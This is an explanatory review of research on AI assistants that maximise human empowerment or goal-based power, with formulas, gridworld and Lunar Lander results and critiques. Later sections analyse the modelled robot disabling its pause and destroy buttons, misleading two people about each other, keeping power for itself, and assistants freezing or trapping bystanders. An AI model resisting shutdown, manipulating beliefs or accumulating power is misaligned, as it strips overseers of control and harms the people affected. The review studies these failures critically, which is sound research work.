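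Goal inference works best when the list of candidate goals is short and correct. When it isn't, the assistant sometimes puts a block on top of the real goal. The human then waits beside the block, which gives the assistant no new information, so both stay stuck. An assistant that maximises the human's empowerment would move the block because it is in the human's way. This is a fair demonstration of how a wrong guess can persist, but a real person would probably complain or point.

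### Sharing control of a lunar lander

In the gridworld, the assistant estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of actions and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. This method is too slow for an assistant that learns while someone is using it, and counting end states doesn't work when positions vary continuously. Du and colleagues therefore used a faster proxy, in which the assistant simulates a few random sequences from each state and computes the variance of where they end.

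Unlike empowerment, variance depends on distance. Four places in a row, one metre apart, have a variance of 1.25, while two places ten metres apart have a variance of 25. The proxy therefore scores the two places far higher, although four equally likely outcomes give 2 bits of empowerment and two give 1. In the gridworld, the proxy still did well, with success rates of 99% in the corner and 100% in the centre, but the human needed 8.79 and 6.71 steps respectively.

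The main test was Lunar Lander, a video game most people find very hard, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot shares the controls and can override the player's input. It is rewarded for landing in the right place, but it isn't given the flags' location, and its record of the player's inputs covers only the last 20. Du and colleagues trained one copilot with this reward alone and another with the reward plus a small bonus for the variance of the lander's final position over ten simulated sequences.

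The first tests used simulated pilots with various faults. A pilot who pressed the wrong control 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of games when flying alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. For a pilot who tended to repeat the previous action, success rates with the two copilots were about equal, at 38.4% and 37.3%.

In the user study, 20 people practised for 25 games and then played 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. The researchers varied which copilot came first so that extra practice would not favour either one. Players succeeded in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier, with average ratings of 6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point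 scale. They rated their own control higher too (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

The copilot clearly helped people land, but the evidence that it made them feel more in control is weaker. Several players said that it kept the lander stable but somewhat reduced their control over moving left and right. If c was too high, the copilot mostly ignored the player's input and hovered.

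The four reviewers of *AvE* (2020) for the machine learning conference NeurIPS liked the user study, but all had concerns about the proxy. One thought it differed too much from empowerment for the method to count as an application of it. Another imagined a powered wheelchair designed to empower its user. Using a pedestrian crossing almost always gets the user to the other side, while jaywalking can end in many ways, so a wheelchair that maximised variance might favour jaywalking. True empowerment would subtract the uncertainty that the user can't control, as it did for the jamming doors. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy assumes about the same amount of noise everywhere.

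The same reviewer noticed that the copilot was rewarded for landing and could remember the player's inputs, which together gave it an incentive to infer the goal. The user study therefore shows that an empowerment bonus can improve an assistant that already has some idea of the task, but not that the bonus would be enough alone. Another reviewer observed that, in both test environments, having more reachable states directly raises the human's chance of reaching the goal.

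People have since done much better at this game with an assistant that doesn't use empowerment. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight players landed at the goal 14% of the time alone and 91.7% of the time with the assistant. The assistant also scored higher than an ordinary copilot for preserving the players' autonomy.

### Counting choices by watching

Calculating someone's empowerment requires a list of their possible actions and a simulator to try them in. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn just by watching. They measured the "choice" of the agent it helps, which they call the leader, in three ways:

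Discrete choice: the number of states the leader can reach within n steps

Entropic choice: the entropy of the leader's state after n steps

Immediate choice: the entropy of the leader's next action

All three use the leader's actual policy instead of searching for the best distribution. If each action has only one possible result, entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and its later state. The assistant calculates entropic choice with its own actions held fixed, so that its own movements don't count toward the result.

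When results are uncertain, entropic choice can rise through bad luck, without the person gaining any freedom. If someone always heads for the kitchen and the door always works, they always end up there, so their entropic choice is 0. If the door jams half the time, their entropic choice rises to 1 bit. Immediate choice has a different weakness, since an assistant could raise it by making a person less sure of what to do next.

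The case for the method rests on a theorem by Turner and colleagues, which shows that, under certain symmetries, most reward functions favour actions that keep more states within reach. As Franzmeyer and colleagues say, this makes giving someone more choice a reasonable approach when you don't know what they want, but it isn't guaranteed to help with any particular goal.

Two small gridworlds illustrate both parts of this. In one, the leader wants an apple behind a door that stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch. Assistants that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on the switch. In the other, the door is always open, and the apple is at the end of a dead-end corridor. Some assistants that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few choices inside the corridor. Those that looked further ahead and gave enough weight to the future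 stayed out of the way.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Assistance via Empowerment in both worlds with horizons of one to twelve steps. It opened the door at horizons of two to five steps and left the corridor clear at one or two, so only a horizon of two worked in both. Choosing that horizon in advance would have required knowing where the apple was. The researchers suspect that the variance proxy mixes the assistant's own freedom of movement with the leader's.

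The larger tests went better. In a foraging game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. An assistant that maximised the leader's immediate choice helped the leader collect about as many apples as one that received the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three such assistants learned to shield the leader from its pursuers better than assistants that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because immediate choice gives feedback at every step, whereas the reward mostly changes when a pursuer catches the leader. In both games, however, they calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy. An assistant that could only watch the leader would have to estimate that policy first.

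Another experiment didn't involve moving through space. An assistant distributed three kinds of resource between two consumers, each of whom wanted only two of the three kinds. The consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the assistant handed resources out at random, and about 7% to 8% of the time when it maximised their choice. An assistant that knew their preferences did about as well as the one that maximised choice.

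### Learning what people's actions lead to

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the calculation practical in larger environments. They use effective empowerment, which is the information a person's actions carry into later states under the policy they actually follow:

effective empowerment = the expected value of Σ γᵗ · I(human's action at time t; future state)

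The future state comes from a random time after t, with nearer times more likely. The assistant also plans ahead, so it can reduce the human's control now to give them more later.

To estimate this, the assistant trains neural networks to recognise which future states really followed from a given situation and which came from elsewhere in its experience. One network knows what the human just did and another doesn't. The difference between their predictions gives the assistant its reward, which is approximately:

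log [ P(future state | current state, human's action) / P(future state | current state) ]

Suppose the person in the hall is equally likely to choose any of the four options, and they choose the kitchen and get there. Someone who didn't know their choice would have given the kitchen a probability of 1/4, while someone who knew would have given it 1. The reward is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If every door is locked, the person stays in the hall whatever they choose, so both probabilities are 1 and the reward is 0. The robot therefore gets more reward when the person's choices affect where they end up.

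Myers and colleagues first tested their method in the same gridworld with blocks. With two blocks, it learned more slowly than Assistance via Empowerment but eventually did about as well. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better, and Assistance via Empowerment did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then tested their method in Overcooked, a cooking game in which the assistant passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated human that imitates real players. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

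| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues' method | Inferring the human's reward | Assistance via Empowerment | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored about 20% to 40% more than the random assistant, which is a better comparison than the competing methods because they rarely beat it. In one game, the new method's assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was already nearly full. This gave the human's action more effect.

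The method requires observing the human's actions, which is harder outside a game, and it assumes the designer has already decided whose actions these are. Myers and colleagues didn't test it with real people. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code.

### When does more empowerment help?

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment, E, and how well the human does:

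√E ≤ (β/e) · J

J is the human's average reward over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number β describes how reliably the human picks better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.718. Rearranging the result shows that J is at least (e/β) · √E, so a high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward.

The argument has two steps. First, the immediate effects of a single action fade over a very long horizon, so the action gives information about the distant future only through what it reveals about the human's goal. Second, because the human chooses somewhat randomly, their actions can reveal much about the goal only if some actions serve it much better than others. A human whose actions are that informative must be earning a good deal of reward.

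The proof requires that the human be equally likely to have any reward function over the possible states, that every state be reachable in the long run, and that the discount factor be close enough to 1. The second requirement is hard to reconcile with irreversible harm, because the proof treats the distant future as independent of where the human started. For example, someone who has fallen down the stairs may never return to their earlier state.

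Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem only gives a lower bound on the human's reward. An assistant could raise E, and with it the bound, while the human's actual reward fell. The bound is also lower for a more reliable human, because β is in the denominator. And since J is an average over possible goals, it can be high while a particular person's goal remains out of reach.

This matters because achieving a goal often means giving up options. A lander on the ground can't go anywhere else, so a copilot that gives too much weight to empowerment hovers instead of landing. The apple in the dead end is a similar case. In a more serious example from Myers and colleagues, a family that has a child will have far fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having one.

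An assistant can therefore help someone without knowing their goal when an obstacle, such as a locked door or the blocks around the simulated human, gets in the way of most things they might want. Increasing their empowerment can do harm when their goal requires commitment. Du and colleagues accept that goal inference is better when it is accurate, and suggest combining it with empowerment. Their gridworld indicates how this might work, with the assistant inferring a goal until the human gets stuck and then switching to empowerment.

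### Control over things nobody cares about

Empowerment also counts differences that don't matter to anyone. Suppose the robot's map divides the hall into 100 squares of floor, all of which the person can reach in the time considered, but treats each room as a single place. With the doors open, the person can reach 103 places, or about 6.69 bits. With all three doors locked, they can still reach 100, or 6.64 bits. Shutting the person in then reduces their empowerment by 0.04 bits instead of 2. A robot could more than make up for that by clearing a few boxes off the floor, which would give the person more squares to stand on.

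*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that there is no limit to how bad this can get. In its example, a human has four possible goals and three moves. The robot can either activate a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals, which blocks every goal, or freeze the switches, which lets the human reach whichever goal they want.

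With the board active, the human can flip one of the seven switches or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the switches frozen, they can reach one of four goals at any of three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the human's empowerment therefore chooses the active board, even though it is useless. Adding switches widens the gap without limit.

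Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories here, whereas Klyubin and colleagues counted only final states, but the result is the same. After three moves, the board can be in 64 positions, or 6 bits. The alternative has five final states, or about 2.32 bits.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people get the outcome they were trying for. Suppose the robot rewires all the buttons in the hall, so that the kitchen button now opens the office, for example. The person still has 2 bits of empowerment, because each button still leads to a different room, but they will keep ending up in the wrong room until they learn the new layout.

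Those cases were constructed, so to test more ordinary ones, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. They compared empowerment with goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. The two measures picked the same best state in 57.8% of the environments, compared with 2% expected by chance. But every outcome was a possible goal, so these environments contained no useless switches.

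They also proved that empowerment is never lower than goal revelation. So a person who can reliably achieve any one of N mutually exclusive goals has at least log₂ N bits of empowerment. Very low empowerment therefore reliably indicates that someone can't do much of what they might want, but high empowerment doesn't show that they can. This makes the measure more trustworthy for detecting when someone lacks options than as something to maximise.

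One reply to the objection is to count only what the person can perceive. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as the options "available and visible" to an organism. This excludes changes the person can't see, such as rearranged dust, but it still counts many visible ones they don't care about, such as the flipping of a switch they have no use for.

A designer can also choose which features count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this for systems with continuous movement by adding a "sensor", a matrix that selects the parts of the state an agent seeks to control. It then approximates the effect of the agent's actions as linear, adds some noise to the sensor's output so that the capacity is finite, and computes the best way to divide limited effort among the directions in which actions have an effect.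 In the hall, a sensor whose output included only which room the person was in would bring their empowerment back to 2 bits. But choosing the sensor requires knowing something about what the person wants, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

Effective empowerment also avoids this problem. Someone who only cares about the four goals won't touch the switches, so the board gives them 0 bits. If the switches are frozen and each goal is equally likely, their actions determine which goal they reach, which gives them 2 bits. The robot would then make the right choice without being told the goals.

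But effective empowerment ignores options that people would never use under their present policy. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) compares two agents locked in separate rooms and attributes higher effective empowerment to the one with a key, even if it doesn't choose to leave. Under the formula, this is true only if there is some chance that the agent will leave. If you would never use the fire exit under your present policy, a robot can brick it up without lowering your effective empowerment. Your standard empowerment would fall, because it includes everything you could do.

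*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures empowerment by counting the goals a person could attain instead of the states they could reach. Useless switches then add nothing to a person's empowerment, while a fire exit adds to it if leaving the building is one of the possible goals.

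## Can a measure of others' power allow for goals, human error and fairness?

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed an AI whose only objective is to give people power, which they define as the ability to attain a wide range of goals. The AI doesn't try to guess what anyone wants. Their 2026 revision is a theory paper that derives most of the formulas from axioms. Their measure, goal-based power, starts with a person's chance of attaining a single goal, then combines these chances across goals, people, time and possible futures.

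### The power of one person

A goal is a set of states that someone might want to bring about, such as being in the kitchen. A person's ability to attain it from state s is:

C(s, goal) = 1 if s already meets the goal

C(s, goal) = γ · (expected value of C in the next state) if it doesn't

C is 0 if the goal has become impossible. The discount factor γ represents the person's patience. If they are certain to reach the street in six steps and γ is 0.99, C is 0.99⁶, or about 0.94.

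The expected value depends on what the person would really do if they had this goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest modelling people as acting partly from habit and partly by noisy choice, in which better actions are more likely but mistakes happen. A rationality parameter β sets how reliably people pick the better action. The model can also include social norms and what people expect of each other.

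The person's power, in bits, is:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, goal)^ζ, summed over all their possible goals

With every door unlocked, the person in the hall can attain any of four goals, so their goal-based power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits if we ignore discounting. If the robot rewires the door buttons, as in the earlier example, their empowerment stays at 2 bits. But until they learn the new layout, the only goal they can attain is staying in the hall, so their goal-based power is 0.

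The reliability parameter ζ is greater than 1, which makes one dependable option worth more than two doubtful ones. If each door jams half the time and ζ is 2, the sum is 1 + 3 · 0.5² = 1.75, which gives log₂ 1.75 ≈ 0.81 bits. This happens to equal the person's empowerment in the same situation. If ζ is 3, the result is 0.46 bits.

Power can also be negative. If the robot drags the person to one of the four places at random, each goal has a chance of 1/4 whatever they do, and with ζ = 2 their power is log₂(4 · 1/16) = −2 bits. If it always drags them to the office, their power is 0 bits, the same as if it had locked them in the hall. Heitzig and Potham see ζ = 2 as a natural choice partly because it makes the scale symmetric, here from −2 to 2. But it seems odd to rate the person's power higher when the robot always picks the office than when it picks at random, since they can't affect where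 they end up in either case.

The axioms explain the formula's shape. Power should treat all goals alike and rise whenever any goal becomes more attainable. Goals that are equally attainable in two situations, including those unattainable in both, should not affect the comparison between them. These conditions require the formula to sum some function of each C. Shifting some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power, and multiplying every chance by the same factor shouldn't change which situation ranks higher. The only functions that meet both conditions raise C to an exponent above 1. The logarithm is there because a person's power over two unrelated parts of the world should add up.

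The axioms don't determine which goals to count, and the measured power depends heavily on that choice. The list of goals has to cover every possible outcome, because otherwise the formula might take the logarithm of 0. The 2026 revision considers treating every possible state as a goal, so that designers don't have to choose a list. But this would bring back a problem with empowerment, because useless switches and individual squares of floor would count again. A designer can exclude them only by deciding that nobody could care about them. The AI could also learn over time which goals are more likely and weight them accordingly, but then it would be inferring people's goals, at least in part.

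### Combining the power of different people

An AI that added up everyone's bits could take all of one person's options to give someone else more. Heitzig and Potham's formula for the current power of a whole population prevents some of these trades:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I(s)), summed over all people

Suppose four people have 1 bit each, and the inequality parameter ξ is 2. Each contributes 2⁻² = 1/4 to the sum, so the sum is 1 and P is 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the sum is above 1 and P is negative, however much power the other three gain. In general, gains for up to 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with 1 bit each can't make up for taking someone's last bit.

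Gains for several people can outweigh one person's loss. If there are five people, the sum starts at 1.25, and the robot can increase P by taking one person's only bit if this gives each of the other four more than 2 bits. To rule this out in a population of eight billion, ξ would have to be about 33. Someone with 1 bit more than the weakest person would then contribute about eight billion times less to the sum, so the robot would ignore almost everyone except the weakest.

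The protection is also weaker when people have more options. With ξ = 1, which Heitzig and Potham used in 2025, taking one option from a person who has many is acceptable if someone else with just as many gains two, or someone with twice as many gains five.

The axioms are similar to those for individual power. The formula should treat people alike, and people whose power is the same in two situations shouldn't affect which situation ranks higher. Adding a person with unlimited power should make no difference, because the aim is to prevent disempowerment. Reducing everyone's power by the same number of bits shouldn't change the ranking. The designer can also require either that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, or that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another, equally powerful person. Either requirement leads to the same formula.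 Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it as a way of giving everyone minimal individual rights.

However, the AI doesn't always divide resources equally. If a resource gives people power in proportion to how much they have, the AI will split it evenly between two people. But if small amounts are of little use, so that m units give someone m² bits of power, then with ξ = 1 the AI will give a single unit entirely to one person, though it would split two units equally.

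### Later power, uncertain power and soft maximisation

The robot also has to compare power now with power later. For a particular sequence of states, the formula is:

T = −log₂ Σ γᵣᵗ · 2^(−η · P(state at time t))

Here γᵣ is the robot's own discount factor, and η sets how strongly it penalizes uneven power over time. Suppose there is one person, ξ and η are both 1, and we ignore discounting. If the person has 2 bits of power at each of two moments, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, and T is 1. If they have 4 bits and then none, the sum is 1/16 + 1, and T is about −0.09. The robot therefore won't give someone a burst of power that leaves them helpless afterwards.

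Because the robot can't be sure what will happen, it averages over possible futures:

L = −log₂ [expected value of (2^(−T))^ρ]

If ρ is 1 and we look at a single moment, an even chance of 4 bits or 0 bits scores about 0.91, so the robot would choose to give the person 1 bit for certain, even though the gamble averages 2 bits.

The robot is this cautious partly because Heitzig and Potham chose formulas that favour steady and predictable power. For both time and uncertainty, the axioms also allow a plain average or a formula that favours unevenness.

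The robot then chooses among its actions at random, with better actions more likely:

probability of an action ∝ 2^(βᵣ · Q)

Q is the long-term power the robot expects after the action, in bits. If βᵣ is 5, an action that is 1 bit better than another is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to be chosen. With an infinite βᵣ, the robot would always take the best action. Heitzig and Potham keep βᵣ finite because the measure may miss something important about power, and an AI that maximized the measure might sacrifice whatever was missing.

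This kind of softness is risky because the robot always has some chance of taking any available action. If one of its switches would destroy the world, it will eventually flip that switch by mistake if it has enough opportunities. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could plan as if it will make many mistakes later, but use a higher βᵣ when it chooses an action.

### Menus, confirmation and commitments

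An AI that maximises empowerment would offer someone as many choices as possible. One that increases goal-based power has a reason to stop, because people make mistakes. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the person picks from k options that each achieve a different goal, and they pick the one they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1). The best number of options is about:

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is 6.4, and the whole number that gives the most power is six.

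| Options | Chance of picking the intended one | Goal-based power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

Even with the best menu, the person picks the wrong option 40% of the time. A designer who finds this too high can increase ζ to 3, which shortens the menu to three options and reduces the error rate to 21%. The model assumes that every extra option makes mistakes more likely. This is plausible for a row of unfamiliar buttons, but less so for an alphabetical list of names.

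Allowing for mistakes also gives the robot a reason to check before it obeys. Suppose a person wants the robot to do either A or B. The robot can act on the first order or ask for one or more confirmations, and it starts again if the answers don't all agree. Each order or confirmation takes one step and is wrong 10% of the time, and the person's discount factor is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 89.1%. One confirmation raises this to 96.4%, but a second lowers it to 95.8% because of the delay, so the robot asks for only one.

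The robot would obey at once if the person made mistakes only 1% of the time, or if they answered at random, since asking for confirmation would then only waste time. These calculations assume that the robot cares only about the person's present power. If it also cares about their later power and the action is irreversible, it has a further reason to delay, because the person keeps the choice until the robot acts. But it should eventually obey, since the person couldn't attain the goal otherwise. An empowerment maximiser assumes the person can use every option perfectly, so it has no reason to ask for confirmation.

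The robot also has a reason to tell people what it will do. Suppose it can open either the kitchen door or the street door, and the person has two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, the person has to guess and has a 1/2 chance of reaching each goal, which gives them −1 bit of power with ζ = 2. If the robot ignores the buttons and opens the kitchen door, the person has 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a person who presses the right one 90% of the time has about 0.70 bits. Empowerment would be 1 bit with or without labels, because the buttons lead to different places.

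Labelling is best only if the person presses the right button more than about 71% of the time. Below that, the robot scores higher by opening a door it chooses itself, so allowing for human error can also give an AI a reason to take decisions away from people.

Heitzig and Potham proved a more general result for a single, fully rational person. If the robot can bind itself to any plan at the start, it does best by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway. They also expect the robot to follow social norms that help people attain their goals. If everyone drives on the right and expects others to do the same, a robot that drives on the left will cause collisions that reduce people's power.

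### Would the AI let people switch it off?

Heitzig and Potham predict that their robot will usually let people pause it but will prevent them from destroying it. A working pause button lets a person attain more goals, such as having the robot paused. If they press it, they lose the robot's help only until they reverse the pause, whereas destroying the robot would remove its help permanently.

In one toy model, the robot assumes that the person will pause or destroy it with fixed probabilities at each step. Suppose the person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot's discount factor is 0.99. The robot leaves the pause button working if the chance of a pause is below about 9%.

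The robot is less cooperative when people depend on it more. If the chance of a pause is only 1%, it disables the pause button when the person could attain fewer than about 49 goals alone. This threshold comes from comparing the two policies using Heitzig and Potham's equations. They give a threshold of about 1, which appears to be an error, and conclude that the robot would disable both buttons only if people had very little power without it. With a threshold of 49, a robot that provides more than half of what someone can do might resist even rare pauses. If the chance of destruction is also 1%, the robot always disables the destroy button. At 0.1%, it leaves that button working only if the person could attain at least 92 goals alone.

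A robot that disables its shutdown button fails a common standard for shutdown safety. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a version of the problem in which an AI must shut down when someone presses a button and must not try to prevent or cause the press. Disabling the button violates the second condition.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a different reason for an AI to accept shutdown. In a model called the off-switch game, the AI is trying to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is, so the person's decision to press the off switch is evidence that the AI should stop. Heitzig and Potham's robot can't learn from the decision in this way because it has no beliefs about people's actual goals.

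The fixed probabilities also leave out the main reason for having such a button. People are most likely to want to destroy a robot that has malfunctioned or misunderstood the world, and such a robot may also be wrong about how much it is helping them. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might break down or become corrupted. The risk of a breakdown would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it. They would also reverse the sign of its objective in futures where it is corrupted, so that it plans for the possibility that it will later try to minimise people's power. They haven't tested either change.

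### Restricting people, gaining power and spreading false beliefs

The robot may also restrict people for their own protection. In one example, it can give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. The person can attain 100 goals while awake but only one, staying alive, in a coma. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step. Few people would object to that. But the robot would treat any choice that permanently removes most of a person's options in much the same way, even if the person has thought it through carefully.

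The robot can also become more powerful than the people it serves. Suppose it opens a series of boxes full of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. In every box, fewer than half of the switches have labels people can read. The robot gives those to a person but keeps the rest, because the person couldn't use them and handing them over would delay opening the next box. It therefore ends up controlling more of the world than the person does. If it has to flip its own switches to get the next box, it also uses this power.

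The last problem is that the robot may mislead people about each other to increase their combined power. Suppose two people with separate goals can each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4, and if neither does, each succeeds with probability 1/6. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. Each does best by doing the opposite of what they expect from the other, so when their expectations are accurate, one cooperates and the other doesn't. But if the robot convinces each of them that the other won't cooperate, both will. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises their combined power from about −3.3 bits to −1.8, so the robot misleads them both. A designer could add a penalty for any gap between what people expect of each other and what they actually do.

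Heitzig and Potham list resistance to shutdown, inequality between people and AI, and manipulation of beliefs among the possible drawbacks of their design. They add that these effects occur only when they increase total human power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This defence works only if the measure captures everything that matters about power. Heitzig and Potham doubted that it does, so they limited how hard the robot maximises it.

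### A single learning experiment

The results on menus, confirmation and buttons come from calculations in small models, and the predictions about social norms are informal arguments. Heitzig and Potham also ran one learning experiment, in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal, a green square. The robot had no information about this goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

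An AI that maximised ordinary empowerment would probably have done the same, because opening the door also lets the person reach more squares. The experiment therefore doesn't test what sets goal-based power apart, such as shorter menus or requests for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach and for tests with real people in large environments with many agents. Their gridworld had only one person, so the robot never had to choose whose power to protect.

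## What happens to bystanders when an AI empowers one person?

An AI that assists one person usually works near other people. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives the example of a hospital robot that helps a nurse while patients and other staff share the ward. The paper calls the assisted person the "user" and anyone else the AI affects a "bystander". Earlier experiments with empowering assistants measured only the user's gains. Yang and colleagues measured bystanders' losses, first in a few hand-designed gridworlds and then, in a revision called *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, in hundreds of random ones.

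### Disempowerment and trade-offs

Suppose the person in the hall has a colleague in the office, whose only door opens into the hall. Boxes block the doors to the kitchen and the street. The person in the hall can stay or go into the office, so they have 1 bit of empowerment if they are equally likely to do either. The colleague can stay or come out, so they also have 1 bit. The robot then piles all the boxes against the office door. The person in the hall now has three options, or 1.58 bits, while the colleague can only stay in the office and has 0 bits.

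Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment as the drop in a bystander's effective empowerment relative to a reference assistant:

disempowerment = B(reference policy) − B(assistant's policy)

B(π) is the bystander's expected effective empowerment if the assistant follows policy π. If the reference assistant leaves the boxes alone, the colleague's disempowerment is 1 bit.

They also proved that a systematic trade-off between two people implies disempowerment. Let U(π) be the user's effective empowerment, and suppose that whatever is better for the user is always worse for the bystander:

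if U(π₁) > U(π₂), then B(π₁) < B(π₂)

If the policy that maximises the user's empowerment gives the user more than the reference policy does, it leaves the bystander with less empowerment than the reference policy would. The same is true when it is compared with any other policy that gives the user less, so the bystander has the least empowerment when the assistant maximises the user's.

The theorem's conclusion is very close to its assumption, and it doesn't show how often such trade-offs occur. A bystander can also be disempowered when there is no trade-off. The robot could have piled the boxes against the kitchen door instead, which would also have given the person in the hall three options and left the colleague free to come out. But a robot that maximises only the user's empowerment has no reason to choose the kitchen door over the office door.

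### A box in a hallway

The first experiments used four small grids. The user starts trapped in a corner. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, and they can stand on the same goal square, so both can succeed. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal.

One grid has boxes that the assistant can push and pull, and a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. The assistant learned to push a box to the right, which shut the bystander in the hallway, and it never pulled the box back. According to Yang and colleagues, the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had moved aside.

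Bystanders also lost empowerment in the other three grids. In one, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, and it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. In another, the assistant had no body and could move any box on the grid. In the last, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did this more and more often during training, although its only reward was the user's empowerment.

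The researchers trained assistants with four objectives: an estimate of empowerment, Du and colleagues' variance proxy, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' discrete and entropic choice. Assistants trained with each objective significantly disempowered the bystander in every grid, so the problem doesn't come from a flaw in any one formula.

Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the grid with the hallway by moving the goals and the key, which people have to touch before a goal counts. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from pushing the box across. The bystander also lost empowerment when the two people had different goals. But every version had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so the 106 cases are closer to one case repeated than to a measure of how common the problem is.

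### Four hundred random layouts

The revised study gives a better idea of how often bystanders are affected. It uses 400 layouts, each a 5×5 grid with randomly placed walls, and measures empowerment three steps ahead. The baseline is an assistant that acts at random.

Yang and colleagues estimate a person's empowerment by simulating each of that person's possible first moves many times. Everyone else moves at random from the start, and the person moves at random after the first move. The estimate is the mutual information between the first move and the person's position after three steps.

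This estimate is much lower than standard empowerment. Someone who takes three steps in a long corridor, each left or right, can end up in four places, so their standard empowerment is 2 bits. The estimate is about 0.31 bits, because the last two steps are random and obscure the effect of the first. Yang and colleagues' original estimate, which also assumed random movement, is a lower bound on standard empowerment, not on effective empowerment as they described it. A person who always follows the same route has an effective empowerment of 0, but the estimate may be well above that.

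In the four versions of the test, assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 43%, 56%, 31% and 27% of layouts. Assistants trained to help the user reach a particular goal disempowered the bystander in 49%, 61%, 58% and 96% of layouts.

The second kind of assistant represents goal inference, but the researchers give it the user's goal, so its higher rates don't come from wrong guesses. Even with the correct goal, it left bystanders worse off than the assistant that pursued empowerment.

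The gap is widest, at 27% against 96%, where the assistant can freeze the bystander. People in these grids can't walk through each other, so a bystander may block the user somewhere on the route to the goal. Freezing the bystander prevents this and carries no penalty for the assistant, so even a small chance of a collision makes it worthwhile. An assistant that maximises empowerment looks only three steps ahead. A bystander on the other side of the grid can't affect where the user will be after three steps, so freezing them brings no reward. A frozen bystander next to the user may even be an obstacle.

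Using a random assistant as the reference probably also widens the gap, because a random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so. If freezing were one of nine possible actions and lasted four steps, a random assistant would keep the bystander frozen more than a third of the time. An assistant that seldom froze anyone could then look harmless by comparison, even if it blocked the bystander with boxes.

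### Interference and failure to help

Yang and colleagues found four ways in which bystanders lost control:

- The assistant stood on the bystander's goal.
- It moved boxes in a way that created a bottleneck.
- It left a trapped bystander without help.
- It froze the bystander.

In three of these cases the assistant interferes with the bystander, who would have been better off without it. The trapped bystander would have been just as trapped without the assistant. This still counts as disempowerment because the reference is an assistant that acts randomly, which sometimes moves boxes in a way that lets the bystander out. If the reference were an assistant that did nothing, the bystander's disempowerment would be 0.

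So the choice of reference determines whether an AI has a duty to rescue people or only a duty not to harm them. A random reference is an odd way to settle this, because how much help the bystander is owed then depends on how often random moves would free them. Ignoring the bystander would count as a large loss if the box takes one push to move, but would hardly count at all if it takes ten pushes in the right order, even though the bystander needs help just as much.

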